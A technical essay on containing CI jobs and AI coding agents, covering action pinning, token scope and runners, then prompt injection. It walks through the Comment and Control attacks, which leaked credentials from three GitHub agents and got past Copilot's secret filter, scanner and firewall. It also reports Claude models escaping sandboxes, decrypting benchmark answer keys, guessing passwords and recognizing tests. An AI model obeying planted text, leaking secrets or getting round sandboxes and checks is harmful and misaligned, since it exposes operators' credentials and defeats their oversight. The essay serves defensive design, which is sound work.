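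Few projects pin their actions to a hash. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that only 6.3% of 382 workflows pinned even one action. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to enforce pinning, which makes any workflow with an unpinned action fail.

Pinning fixes only the action that the workflow names. If that action calls another one by a movable tag, the inner code can still change, much as it did inside tj-actions. GitHub (2026) acknowledged this in March and announced a lock file that would record the hash of every direct and indirect dependency. The job would stop if a hash didn't match. A later GitHub (2026) summary of changes shipped up to July doesn't include the lock file.

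A pinned workflow also misses automatic fixes. GitHub planned to extend the safer behaviour of checkout version 7 to older versions, but only workflows that follow a movable major tag receive it automatically. GitHub's alerts about vulnerable actions also don't cover actions pinned to a hash, so the team has to schedule its own updates. It also has to read what changed in each update, because pinning an action that already contains malicious code keeps that code in place. GitHub's update tool now waits until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, and the malicious tj-actions code would probably have been discovered within that time.

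The same reasoning applies to a container image. An operator can refer to an image by a movable tag or by its digest, which is a hash of its contents. Version A's dependencies stay fixed only if the nightly schedule specifies the image by digest and the script installs nothing when it starts.

### Privileges that match the job

One of the Coinbase workflows that ran the attacker's code had permission to write to everything in its repository. Unit 42 thought the attacker might have been able to add malicious code to the project, but Coinbase removed the workflow in time, and the attacker failed to use its secrets or publish packages. With a read-only token, the same malicious action could have leaked far less.

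GitHub recommends giving a job's token only read access to the code by default and adding permissions to individual jobs as needed. In its example, a job that handles inactive issues has a token that can write to issues and pull requests. Version A needs only write access to issues. That permission is slightly broader than necessary because it covers comments as well as labels, but someone who stole the token could not use it to change the project's code.

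Narrow privileges matter even for a small script in CI, because everything in a GitHub job shares one trust domain. A single compromised component can take every secret the job holds, including those meant for other steps. Teams can reduce the loss by separating jobs with different needs and using short-lived credentials. The 24-hour limit on GitHub's own tokens probably prevented a good deal of harm in March 2025.

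### Version A, premise by premise

The nightly labeller meets all four premises if its authors take some care. Its commands come from a reviewed script in an image that the operator identifies by digest. It compares the text of each issue with a list of patterns, and can pass that text as a variable without placing it in a shell command. Python or JavaScript can do all of this without an image or archive parser. Its token gives access only to issues. The author of a hostile issue can cause it to be mislabelled but can't run code in the container. An ordinary container with the hardened settings of the previous section is therefore enough.

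GitHub's own practice also suggests that a fixed script can run safely in a container. GitHub (2026) offers a small, cheap machine that runs each job in a container instead of a dedicated virtual machine, and it lists automatic issue labelling first among the good uses. However, these containers differ slightly from Docker's default. GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources* says they run without elevated privileges and have "hypervisor level 2 isolation", which it doesn't define.

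Small changes to version A can undo the verdict, and a stronger container is seldom the best remedy.

| Change to version A | Premise that fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It inserts the issue's title into a shell command | Input only as data | Pass the title as a variable |
| It makes previews of attached screenshots with a C library | Input only as data | Use a memory-safe parser, or a separate sandbox without the token |
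| It calls an outside labelling action by tag | No unreviewed changes to dependencies | Pin the action to a commit hash and review updates |
| It runs a test program that a user attached | Fixed commands | Use a disposable machine without credentials |
| It uses an administrator's token | Privileges no wider than the job | Issue a token for issues only |

A virtual machine would help mainly with the screenshots and the attached test program, where hostile code may attack the host. It would not prevent misuse of the administrator's token, which works from inside any sandbox that can reach GitHub.

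### Hosted and self-hosted machines

Checking four premises takes time, and a reviewer can get one wrong, so an operator might reasonably skip the analysis and put every task in a virtual machine. Hosting services already do this for many CI jobs. On the runners it hosts, which are the machines that execute jobs, GitHub creates a new virtual machine for each job and destroys it when the job ends. The exception is the single-processor runner, which uses containers on a shared virtual machine. On the other hosted runners, each job gets a separate kernel and a clean disk even if the user has never considered isolation, and standard runners are free for public repositories.

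In the tj-actions attack, jobs on ordinary GitHub-hosted runners each had a fresh virtual machine, but the malicious code read the secrets inside it and wrote them to the log. A new machine can also load files that an earlier job left in the project's shared cache. Attackers have used a poorly protected workflow to plant files there for a release job to load, and in June 2026 GitHub restricted what less trusted workflows can write to the cache. An operator who relies on hosted runners still has to check how the script handles input, which dependencies it loads and what its credentials allow.

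The choice between a container and a virtual machine matters mostly on self-hosted runners, which are machines that a team operates itself. GitHub doesn't guarantee that these start clean, so hostile code from one job can persist and interfere with the next. GitHub therefore says teams should almost never use them for public repositories, where any user can open a pull request and may get code to run on the machine. Private repositories call for caution too, because anyone who can read and fork the project may be able to run code the same way.

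GitHub warns that even if a self-hosted runner is deleted after each job, it may receive more than one job before the deletion takes effect. If one of these jobs passes a secret on the command line, another may be able to read it from the process list. GitHub offers a "just-in-time" runner that accepts at most one job, but the operator still has to provide a clean environment for it, because reused hardware can carry over information from earlier jobs.

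The build server in the nightly example is a self-hosted machine that also holds the key for signing releases. If version A meets the premises, a virtual machine adds protection only against a mistake in that assessment. A mistake is unlikely for a script that compares text with a list of keywords, but the signing key is valuable enough that the team may not want to take the risk. Because the project is public, the team could move the labeller to a GitHub-hosted runner for free, where it would have no access to the key.

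## What changes when a model chooses the actions

Version A of the nightly job can satisfy all four premises: fixed commands, input handled only as data, reviewed dependencies and narrow privileges. Version B breaks the first two because a model picks each command after reading text written by strangers, and the model doesn't firmly separate data from instructions.

### One issue, step by step

When a model handles the earlier issue, "Export bug when the file name contains a space", the program around the model, called the harness, first assembles one long text from the operator's instructions, a description of the tools the model can request, and the issue as the stranger wrote it. The model receives this text and returns a request, perhaps a shell command that installs the project's dependencies. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text, and sends everything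 back, so the model chooses each new command based on a longer text. When the model returns a written answer without another request, the harness posts it under the issue and the loop ends.

The commands therefore depend on the issue, the error messages and every file the agent has opened, and outsiders may have written any of these. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes malware checks but still loads a README (a project's introductory file) containing hostile instructions. Closing the issue tracker to strangers would not be enough if version B also reads the documentation of other people's libraries.

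The second premise fails for a different reason. Passing an issue's title as a variable keeps the shell from running it, but language models have no equivalent safeguard. The operator's instructions and the stranger's issue reach the model as parts of the same text. The harness can label the parts, and developers train models to give the operator's part priority, but these measures only make the model less likely to obey the issue. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, large language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions.

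Telling the model to ignore all instructions in an issue wouldn't work either, because a good bug report includes steps to reproduce the fault, and version B exists to carry them out. The model has to distinguish the stranger's instructions that belong to the bug report from those that serve another purpose, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

The third premise usually doesn't hold either, because the agent installs whatever packages a reproduction needs and nobody reviews them first. The operator can still limit the agent's privileges, but it is hard to tell which ones a job needs when nobody knows its steps in advance.

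A harmful action can start with an outsider who plants text where the agent will read it, a user who passes on a harmful request, or the model itself, which sometimes oversteps when nobody has attacked it.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on agents much like version B. He had developed it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the attack worked against three coding agents on GitHub's automation service: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

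Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* explains the name "Comment and Control" as a play on "command and control", the usual term for the channel attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. Guan needed no server of his own because his instructions arrived in GitHub titles and comments, and the stolen credentials left through GitHub too.

Claude Code Security Review looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests. Guan opened a pull request with a malicious title, which the tool copied into the model's standing instructions without sanitizing it. The agent ran the commands in the title, then posted a public comment that listed an Anthropic key and a GitHub token among its security findings. Guan attacked Gemini CLI Action with an issue containing a passage made to look like a trusted section of the prompt. That agent posted its own Gemini key in a comment.

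Copilot Agent had three additional defences: a filter that kept secrets out of the agent's shell, a scanner that looked for secrets in its output, and a network firewall. The attack got past all three and leaked four credentials. The filter left the secrets in the process that had started the shell, the scanner missed them because they had been altered, and the firewall allowed the agent to send code to the repository because that is part of the agent's job.

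The Copilot attack required a person to assign the malicious issue to the agent. That person could easily miss the instructions because they were in text that GitHub doesn't display. The other two attacks required no action by the victim, since GitHub starts such workflows automatically when somebody opens a pull request or comments on an issue.

GitHub normally withholds secrets from workflows started by a fork's pull request, so the attack on the Claude tool should work mainly where a project uses a more privileged trigger or where the attacker can already push code to the repository. That protection doesn't cover version B, which reads issues instead of pull requests.

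None of the three attacks involved an escape, so running the job in a virtual machine would not have stopped the theft. The agent could not have leaked the secrets without access to them.

All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025. It raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, paid him $100, revised the security section of its documentation and blocked one command that the attack had used. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the model's instructions. GitHub first replied that it could not reproduce the problem, then paid $500 in March 2026 and classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. That month it published plans for narrower access to secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic.

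Guan considers the fixes superficial because Google's agent has the same tools as before and Anthropic's review agent still has more tools than a review requires. He did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's change. According to The Next Web, none of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, the public identifier that vulnerability scanners look for. A team pinned to an older version of one of these tools might never learn of the problem.

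### How often injections succeed

Guan showed that injections work against products in common use, but a few successful demonstrations do not establish how often attacks succeed. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. It has a commercial interest in them, though outside testers supply many of the attacks. In May 2026 Anthropic reported results for its model Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts the text after each failure.

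If attempts were independent and each had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 100, that gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The measured figure is lower, although one might expect an adaptive attacker to do better because it learns from failures.

Rounding could explain this gap, because a single-attempt rate of 0.055% also rounds to 0.1% and would give 5.4% after 100 attempts. It can't explain the gap in tests with higher rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older Claude model on a Gray Swan benchmark. The system card, a safety report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, gives results from a newer benchmark, including some for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests differ, so the rows below are not a ranking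 of the models.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

The likely explanation is that successful attacks cluster in some situations, while others hold up against everything the attacker tries. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5, an automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of the 8,000 attempts succeeded. If those successes had fallen at random, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one, but only 13 did. An operator whose task resembles one of those 13 faces a much higher risk than the average rate, and has no easy way to find out.

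The newer benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic selected from a public competition because they worked well across several models. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but it tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. The automated attacker in the coding test had trained on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models, so an attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might do better.

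Attack success rates also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. Attempts against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45% of the time in Anthropic's coding test and 29.7% in its browser test. Version B mostly works in a shell, so the coding figures are the closest match, but they won't apply if an operator later gives it a browser.

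These percentages measure how often hostile text succeeds once a model has read it, not how often version B will go wrong. Every text in such a test is hostile, but on most nights the issue tracker may contain none. Suppose the project receives ten hostile issues a year and each has a 0.2% chance of success. The chance of at least one successful injection is then about 2% a year. If somebody sends ten a night, the same formula gives more than 99.9%, though clustering would reduce that by an unknown amount. The model is the same in both cases, and the operator doesn't control how many hostile issues arrive.

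Anthropic considers its adaptive tests harsher than real conditions, because real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up and risk detection each time they try. Both points are weaker for an unattended job on a public project. Anyone can normally read the project's workflow file, which often includes the agent's instructions, so an attacker can copy the setup and practise on it in private. Nobody is watching the tracker at night, and reading the logs the next morning may not help much because, as Anthropic notes, a successful theft appears in them only as an authorized request.

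### A harmful request from a trusted user

In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it, as colleagues often do. The employee gave it to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of the prompt was routine set-up instructions, but one step told the agent to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of the team's 25 runs. The hostile text in this exercise came from the user, whereas most injection tests hide it in material that the model reads during a task.

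The 96% success rate comes from one well-written prompt, so it is weak evidence of how often other harmful requests would succeed. It is still far above the 0.1% that Anthropic reports for injections. Anthropic's defences in the model rely on what the user appears to intend, and here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same with this script. It concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing request.

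Nobody types prompts into version B at night, but a maintainer may still add hostile text to its standing instructions by copying a ready-made prompt from a forum or accepting a contributor's small improvement to the instruction file. The model is most likely to follow text placed there, and the job would do so every night. A team can reduce this risk by reviewing changes to the instructions as carefully as changes to code.

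A prompt written as a user's request can also become an injection if an agent reads it elsewhere. After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a marker string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

Settings files carry a related risk. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code processed input from a project before asking the user whether to trust it. In the simplest case, a settings file in a downloaded project could make Claude Code run a command chosen by the file's author at startup. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer. An unattended job has no user to ask, so its operator must decide beforehand whether the agent may load settings from the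 code it examines.

### Overstepping without an attacker

A model can also take a harmful action no one requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognize a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. It says that less capable models make more obvious errors, while more capable ones are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

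Version B could run into such a situation on any night. Suppose an honest user reports a fault that appears only with a private package, which the agent has no permission to download. The agent searches the disk, finds a token that another job left behind, and uses it to download the package. A defence against prompt injection would not catch this, because the issue contained no hostile text.

During internal use of Opus 5 before its release, Anthropic's monitoring caught some attempts by the model to get around network restrictions and a few to access a service illegitimately. In one case, an early version guessed passwords after an accidental logout. The finished model was less reckless than its predecessors overall, but it ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5. An operator therefore can't count on the model to follow a rule in the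 prompt, such as "use only the token provided".

A later test measured this behaviour on a larger scale. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Mythos 5.2 (released in November 2026) in 3.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%.

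The scenarios were meant to tempt the models, so the rate for ordinary bug reports is probably much lower. But compared with earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may come from models recognizing tests, and the published figures don't show how much.

### Human approval and automatic checks

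When a person works with an agent, the usual safeguard is a prompt that asks for permission before a risky action. Claude Code originally required approval to change files, run shell commands or use the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them, a problem it calls approval fatigue. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but a person who approves requests that often can easily miss one they should have refused.

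Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this to mean that they stop checking individual steps and step in only when the agent goes off course. In Version B, no one is there to refuse a command or notice that the run has gone wrong. Adding an approval prompt for every command would provide less protection than expected, because attention fades quickly, and would remove most of the benefit of automation.

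Claude Code's auto mode replaces many of these prompts with a classifier, a second model that checks proposed commands and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. By Anthropic's figures, it misses about 17% of overeager actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless commands. If version B attempted an overeager action on one night in a hundred, about 0.6 such actions a year would run with the classifier, compared with 3.65 without it.

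Wrongly blocked commands matter more when nobody is there to overrule the classifier. If each run contains 50 harmless commands and the errors are independent, the classifier will block at least one of them in nearly one run in five. The agent may then find another way to do the work or abandon the issue, and the operator would have to plan for both. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox and says it doesn't replace it.

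### How far better models help

The best argument for worrying less about prompt injection is that models have quickly become better at resisting it. In the coding test, the share of successful attacks fell from 7.03% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, and to 0.18% with an additional check on incoming text. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% between the same two models. Anthropic has stopped reporting the older benchmark because its models did so well on it that the results no longer showed a difference between releases. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who calls Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet".

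The most impressive results came from browser tests, for which professional testers had prepared attacks in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. With auto mode on, none succeeded against Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggests this may solve the problem in browsers, but notes that OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

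Zero successes in 129 scenarios is strong evidence of a low success rate. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Testers also prepared the attacks in advance, whereas an attacker with a particular target can keep looking for new ones.

Progress is also uneven. Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 5 in both the coding test and the browser test without safeguards. On the newer benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 43.9% of the time against the weakest GPT-5.6 variant. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests found low failure rates for attacks in direct messages but higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content.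 The second route is the one open to strangers in version B. An operator who changes models to save money could lose most of the protection even if nothing else changed.

For an unattended job, a model that better resists prompt injection is worth choosing because each hostile issue is less likely to succeed. It doesn't limit what happens after one succeeds, and the improvement in injection tests doesn't apply to harmful requests in the job's own instructions. Anthropic has a commercial interest in promoting the model as the main defence, yet it advises developers to contain the agent through its environment first and influence the model's behaviour second.

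The residual risk an operator can accept depends on what the agent can do. A 0.2% chance that a hostile issue succeeds is easy to tolerate if the attacker can only make the agent apply the wrong one of seven labels. In version B, the same attacker gets a shell, a network connection and whatever credentials the agent can find.

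## Limiting what the model may choose

An operator who can't rely on a model to resist hostile text can let it make fewer decisions. Version A of the nightly job uses no model, and version B lets the model choose every command. Designs between these two differ in how much the model decides after it reads untrusted content. If a program restricts the model to actions it chose before it opened an issue, nothing in the issue can add another action.

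Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs that follow one rule: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so each of their designs gives up some generality.

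### One label from a closed list

A model decides very little when a fixed script asks it for a single label. The script fetches a text, sends it to the model with the permitted labels, checks the answer and acts on it. The model has no tools. Many model services can force an answer into a given format, and as a fallback the script can reject an invalid answer and ask again. An injection can cause a wrong label, but it can't make the script do anything that a harmless text couldn't also trigger.

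Having the model read each text in a separate call also limits what a hostile text can affect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches a folder for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. In their map-reduce pattern, a separate model call reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still write a file that gets sent to accounting, but a fake invoice would have done the same. The file can't change the answer for any other file, as it might if one call read the whole folder.

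This design also uses fewer tokens, the word fragments that models process. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) puts token use at 1,000 to 5,000 for a workflow that calls a model only to interpret or classify something, and at 10,000 to 50,000 when agents direct the work.

### A menu of fixed actions

In the action-selector pattern, the model chooses from a list of actions that developers wrote in advance, and it never receives the results. A shop's chatbot, for example, might only be able to send customers a link to their last order or direct them to the password settings. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this design immune to prompt injection because the model never reads the data its actions handle.

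That argument depends on the request being honest. In an issue tracker, the request is a stranger's text, so a hostile issue can lead the model to choose any action on the menu. The operator should therefore judge the menu by its most harmful action. If the model can only ask for a version number or close an issue as a duplicate, a stranger can at most get an issue closed wrongly. The risk grows if the model also supplies part of an action, such as the text of a reply or the options for a test run.

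The program around the model has to enforce the limits on what the model may choose, because a written procedure doesn't. Many agents use "skills", documents that describe how to carry out a task. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues call it a common misconception that a skill specifies a precise workflow (*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, 2026). The model still chooses its tools during the run, and the same skill can lead to different choices.

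Fixing the order of the steps isn't enough either. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes a design in which ordinary code decides when to call the model, but the model may use any tool at each step. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) covers workflows that connect several agents in a fixed graph. Since the graph is in the source code, a reviewer can confirm that an approval step comes before every irreversible action, but the graph doesn't show what an agent will do during its step.

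### A plan made before the model reads anything

Some tasks need several actions that depend on the request. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model reads the trusted request and lists its actions before reading anything else. The surrounding program then allows only the actions on that list.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan has two steps: read the calendar, then email the schedule to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a second email or change the recipient, because the plan already fixes the steps and the address, but it can change the body of the email. The plan protects what security researchers call control-flow integrity, which means that an attacker can't change which actions run or in what order.

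An injection can still do serious harm through the arguments that a plan leaves open. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that commits to only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

Planning ahead is harder when the agent can't predict what it will encounter. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner wrote branches in advance for things that might appear, such as a cookie notice. An average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for tasks with simpler tools. On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, the agents achieved at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen before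 each step.

A branching plan also gives an attacker a chance to influence which branch the agent takes. A fake cookie notice could send the agent down a branch that the planner meant for real notices, and lead it to the attacker's website even though every action is in the plan.

### Two models, only one with tools

Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model receives the trusted request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. An ordinary program passes results between the two models without showing the contents of those results to the privileged model.

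If the job is to email the maintainers a summary of each issue, the privileged model calls the quarantined model to summarize an issue. The program stores the summary under a name such as `$SUMMARY`. The privileged model then requests an email to the maintainers with `$SUMMARY` as its body, and the program inserts the text when it sends the message. The privileged model can keep planning during the run because it reads nothing written by strangers.

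An attacker can write an issue that makes its summary false or puts a malicious link in it, but can't change who receives the email. The summary may still do harm, especially if the recipient is another agent that treats it as an instruction.

### A program that tracks where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a check on the values themselves. A run has four steps:

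1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It calls the tools and, where the program says so, the quarantined model.
3. The interpreter tags each value with information such as where it came from and who may read it, and carries the tags over to anything the program computes from it.
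4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection can only change the value of a variable. A policy can then block harmful uses of that value, such as emailing private data to someone who has no right to read it.

The main test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking and travel tasks in a simulated environment where some of the data contains injections. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) divides the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking section into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that the user's task would never put into the program, so separating the two models is generally enough. In the other 47, the attack could succeed within a legitimate program, so the policies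 matter in those cases.

CaMeL's tags don't catch every leak. Garby and colleagues found that a program can reveal a secret through a branch it doesn't take, because CaMeL updates tags only on the branch that runs. They also found that repeated retries can leak a secret bit by bit.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent instructs another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL without additional policies. One agent included text from a database in a request to another, which followed an instruction in that text and emailed job applicants' data to an outsider. Such failures were rare in their wider tests, where attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran it. The rate fell to 0.0% when the agents passed untrusted values separately from instructions.

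### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's loss of task success in earlier AgentDojo evaluations as comparatively modest. In later runs by other researchers, reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59, though it may have let a few attacks through.

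Garby and colleagues ran each of the 16 banking tasks three times. With GPT-5.2 as the model, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. Both versions separate the two models, so the difference shows how much the policies reduced completion, not how much CaMeL as a whole reduces it compared with an undefended agent. With so few tasks, the margins of error are wide. Both papers also compare CaMeL with a system of their own.

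The policies block many legitimate tasks because those tasks need untrusted data in a sensitive action. A user may ask an agent to pay a bill described in a file, and a policy that forbids payments based on files would block that payment as well as fraudulent ones. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planner can approve such uses in advance. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 runs. Across three models, the attack succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the attacker had replaced the bill with a false one. Tracking can establish that the payment details came from the file, but not whether the bill is genuine.

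False data is a bigger problem for these designs than false instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences on AgentDojo, again with GPT-5.2. Ordinary injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the agent without added defences, so the other designs had little to prevent. The paper also tests 108 attacks that pass off an attacker's data as trustworthy facts, such as the name of a comment's author. These succeeded 49.1% of the time against the same agent. A plan made in advance, two separate models, and CaMeL with normal tracking each let at least 22.2% through. Only CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks how data affects the choice of branch, stopped them all.

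CaMeL still can't replace version B. The steps that reproduce a fault are in the issue, so the planner can't write them down before the issue has been read. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of dual-model systems. One AgentDojo task poses the same problem by telling the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran it, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that included an instruction for each tool and let the file's contents determine which to use. With the policies off, this let attacks succeed that the separation of models should have stopped.

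### Scripts that a model writes once

A developer can also have a model write the script in advance, then review it, freeze it and schedule it, so the model makes no choices when the job runs at night.

In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied an automated form of this approach. A model writes functions of 20 to 50 lines inside templates that developers have already tested. Software scans each function for security flaws, checks its syntax and types, runs it in a sandbox on test data, and compares its output with known answers. The system completed 96% of 400 tasks that required choosing a function and its arguments. Writing the code used 9,600 tokens, less than calling a model every time would have used after about 17 runs.

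The security scan is too weak to replace a human reviewer. It classified 87.5% of its test cases correctly and raised no false alarms, so every error was dangerous code that it accepted. The lead authors work at a company, XY.AI Labs, and are reporting on their own system.

Some projects, such as *Progressive Crystallization*, take records of what an agent did and turn the repeated parts into fixed code. For version B, those records would contain text from strangers' issues. If a model reads them while writing the script, an injection could end up in the code and run every night, so the reviewer should treat the script as a proposal from an outsider.

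In *Agentic Compilation* (2026), the model writes a list of steps for a fixed engine instead of a general-purpose script. That should make review easier, because the engine can run only the kinds of steps its developers built into it.

A team also needs a way to confirm that the script it runs is the one it reviewed. *TraceCompiler* (2026) acknowledges that only the researchers' own statement supports its claim to have frozen the instructions behind its results. The frozen instructions had no version number or audit log, and somebody later changed a helper script. A commit hash for the script and a digest for its image would let anyone check whether either had changed since the review.

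A reviewed and frozen script has to meet the same four premises as version A, whoever wrote it. If nobody has reviewed the script, its commands are still model-chosen actions, even if the model chose them a week earlier.

### Isolation for each design

Fixing the list of tools does little to limit what the model can do if one of the tools is a shell. The argument to a shell is a command, so an attacker whose injection can only falsify an argument can still choose what runs. The same applies to a tool that builds or tests a stranger's code. A task that uses either kind of tool needs a per-task sandbox, even if its plan never changes. If every tool performs one narrow, reviewed operation, such as sending a message to a fixed address, an ordinary container may be enough.

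| Design | What the model decides after reading strangers' text | What an injection can still do | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, frozen script | Nothing | Nothing, unless the script has a flaw | Ordinary container, if the four premises hold |
| Closed label | One label | Cause a wrong label | Ordinary container |
| Menu of fixed actions | One action | Trigger the worst action on the menu | Ordinary container, unless an action runs strangers' code |
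| CaMeL with policies | Values that the policies accept | Put a false value in a permitted call | Depends on the tools |
| Two models | Any value the plan leaves open | Falsify an argument or a text | Depends on the tools |
| Plan made in advance | Any argument the plan leaves open | Falsify an argument or a text | Depends on the tools |
| Free agent with a shell | Every command | Run commands and misuse credentials | Per-task sandbox |

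A model-generated script that nobody has reviewed needs the same isolation as an agent that is free to choose its own actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise want any model-written code to run in a sandbox with only the connections it needs.

### The nightly job as a classifier

The team behind the nightly job could build a version C, which uses a model only to choose a label. In outline, the script looks like this:

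```python
LABELS = {"bug", "feature", "question", "documentation"}

for issue in fetch_new_issues():
    answer = ask_model(INSTRUCTIONS, issue.text)  # no tools
    label = answer if answer in LABELS else "needs-review"
    set_label(issue.number, label)
```

The script takes the issue number from GitHub, not from the model, so a hostile issue can't cause a different one to be labeled. Each call to the model starts afresh with one issue. The script holds the token for setting labels and the key for the model service, and the model receives neither. The script also treats the model's answer as untrusted data, checking it against the list of labels and never placing it in a command.

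Version C can therefore meet the four premises and run in an ordinary container. The provider may change the model without the team's review, which could alter how the job sorts issues but not what it can do to them. However, the team should check what its labels trigger. If another workflow starts version B whenever an issue is labeled "bug", a stranger who gets an issue labeled that way can start an agent with a shell.

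Unlike version A, the classifier can handle wording that a keyword list would miss. It can recognize "the saved file is empty when I use my full name" as a bug report, although the word "bug" never appears. But it can't do the most useful part of version B's job, which is to reproduce the fault and report to a maintainer whether it is real. Given "Export bug when the file name contains a space", it only applies the right label.

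The team can recover a little of this for faults it knows how to test. Developers could write a program that runs the export with any given file name. A model without tools could extract the name from the issue, and the script would pass it to the program as an argument. This would reproduce the example without any model-chosen command, but a stranger would now control an input to the export code, so that code has to handle hostile file names safely. This approach would not help with a fault that nobody had foreseen.

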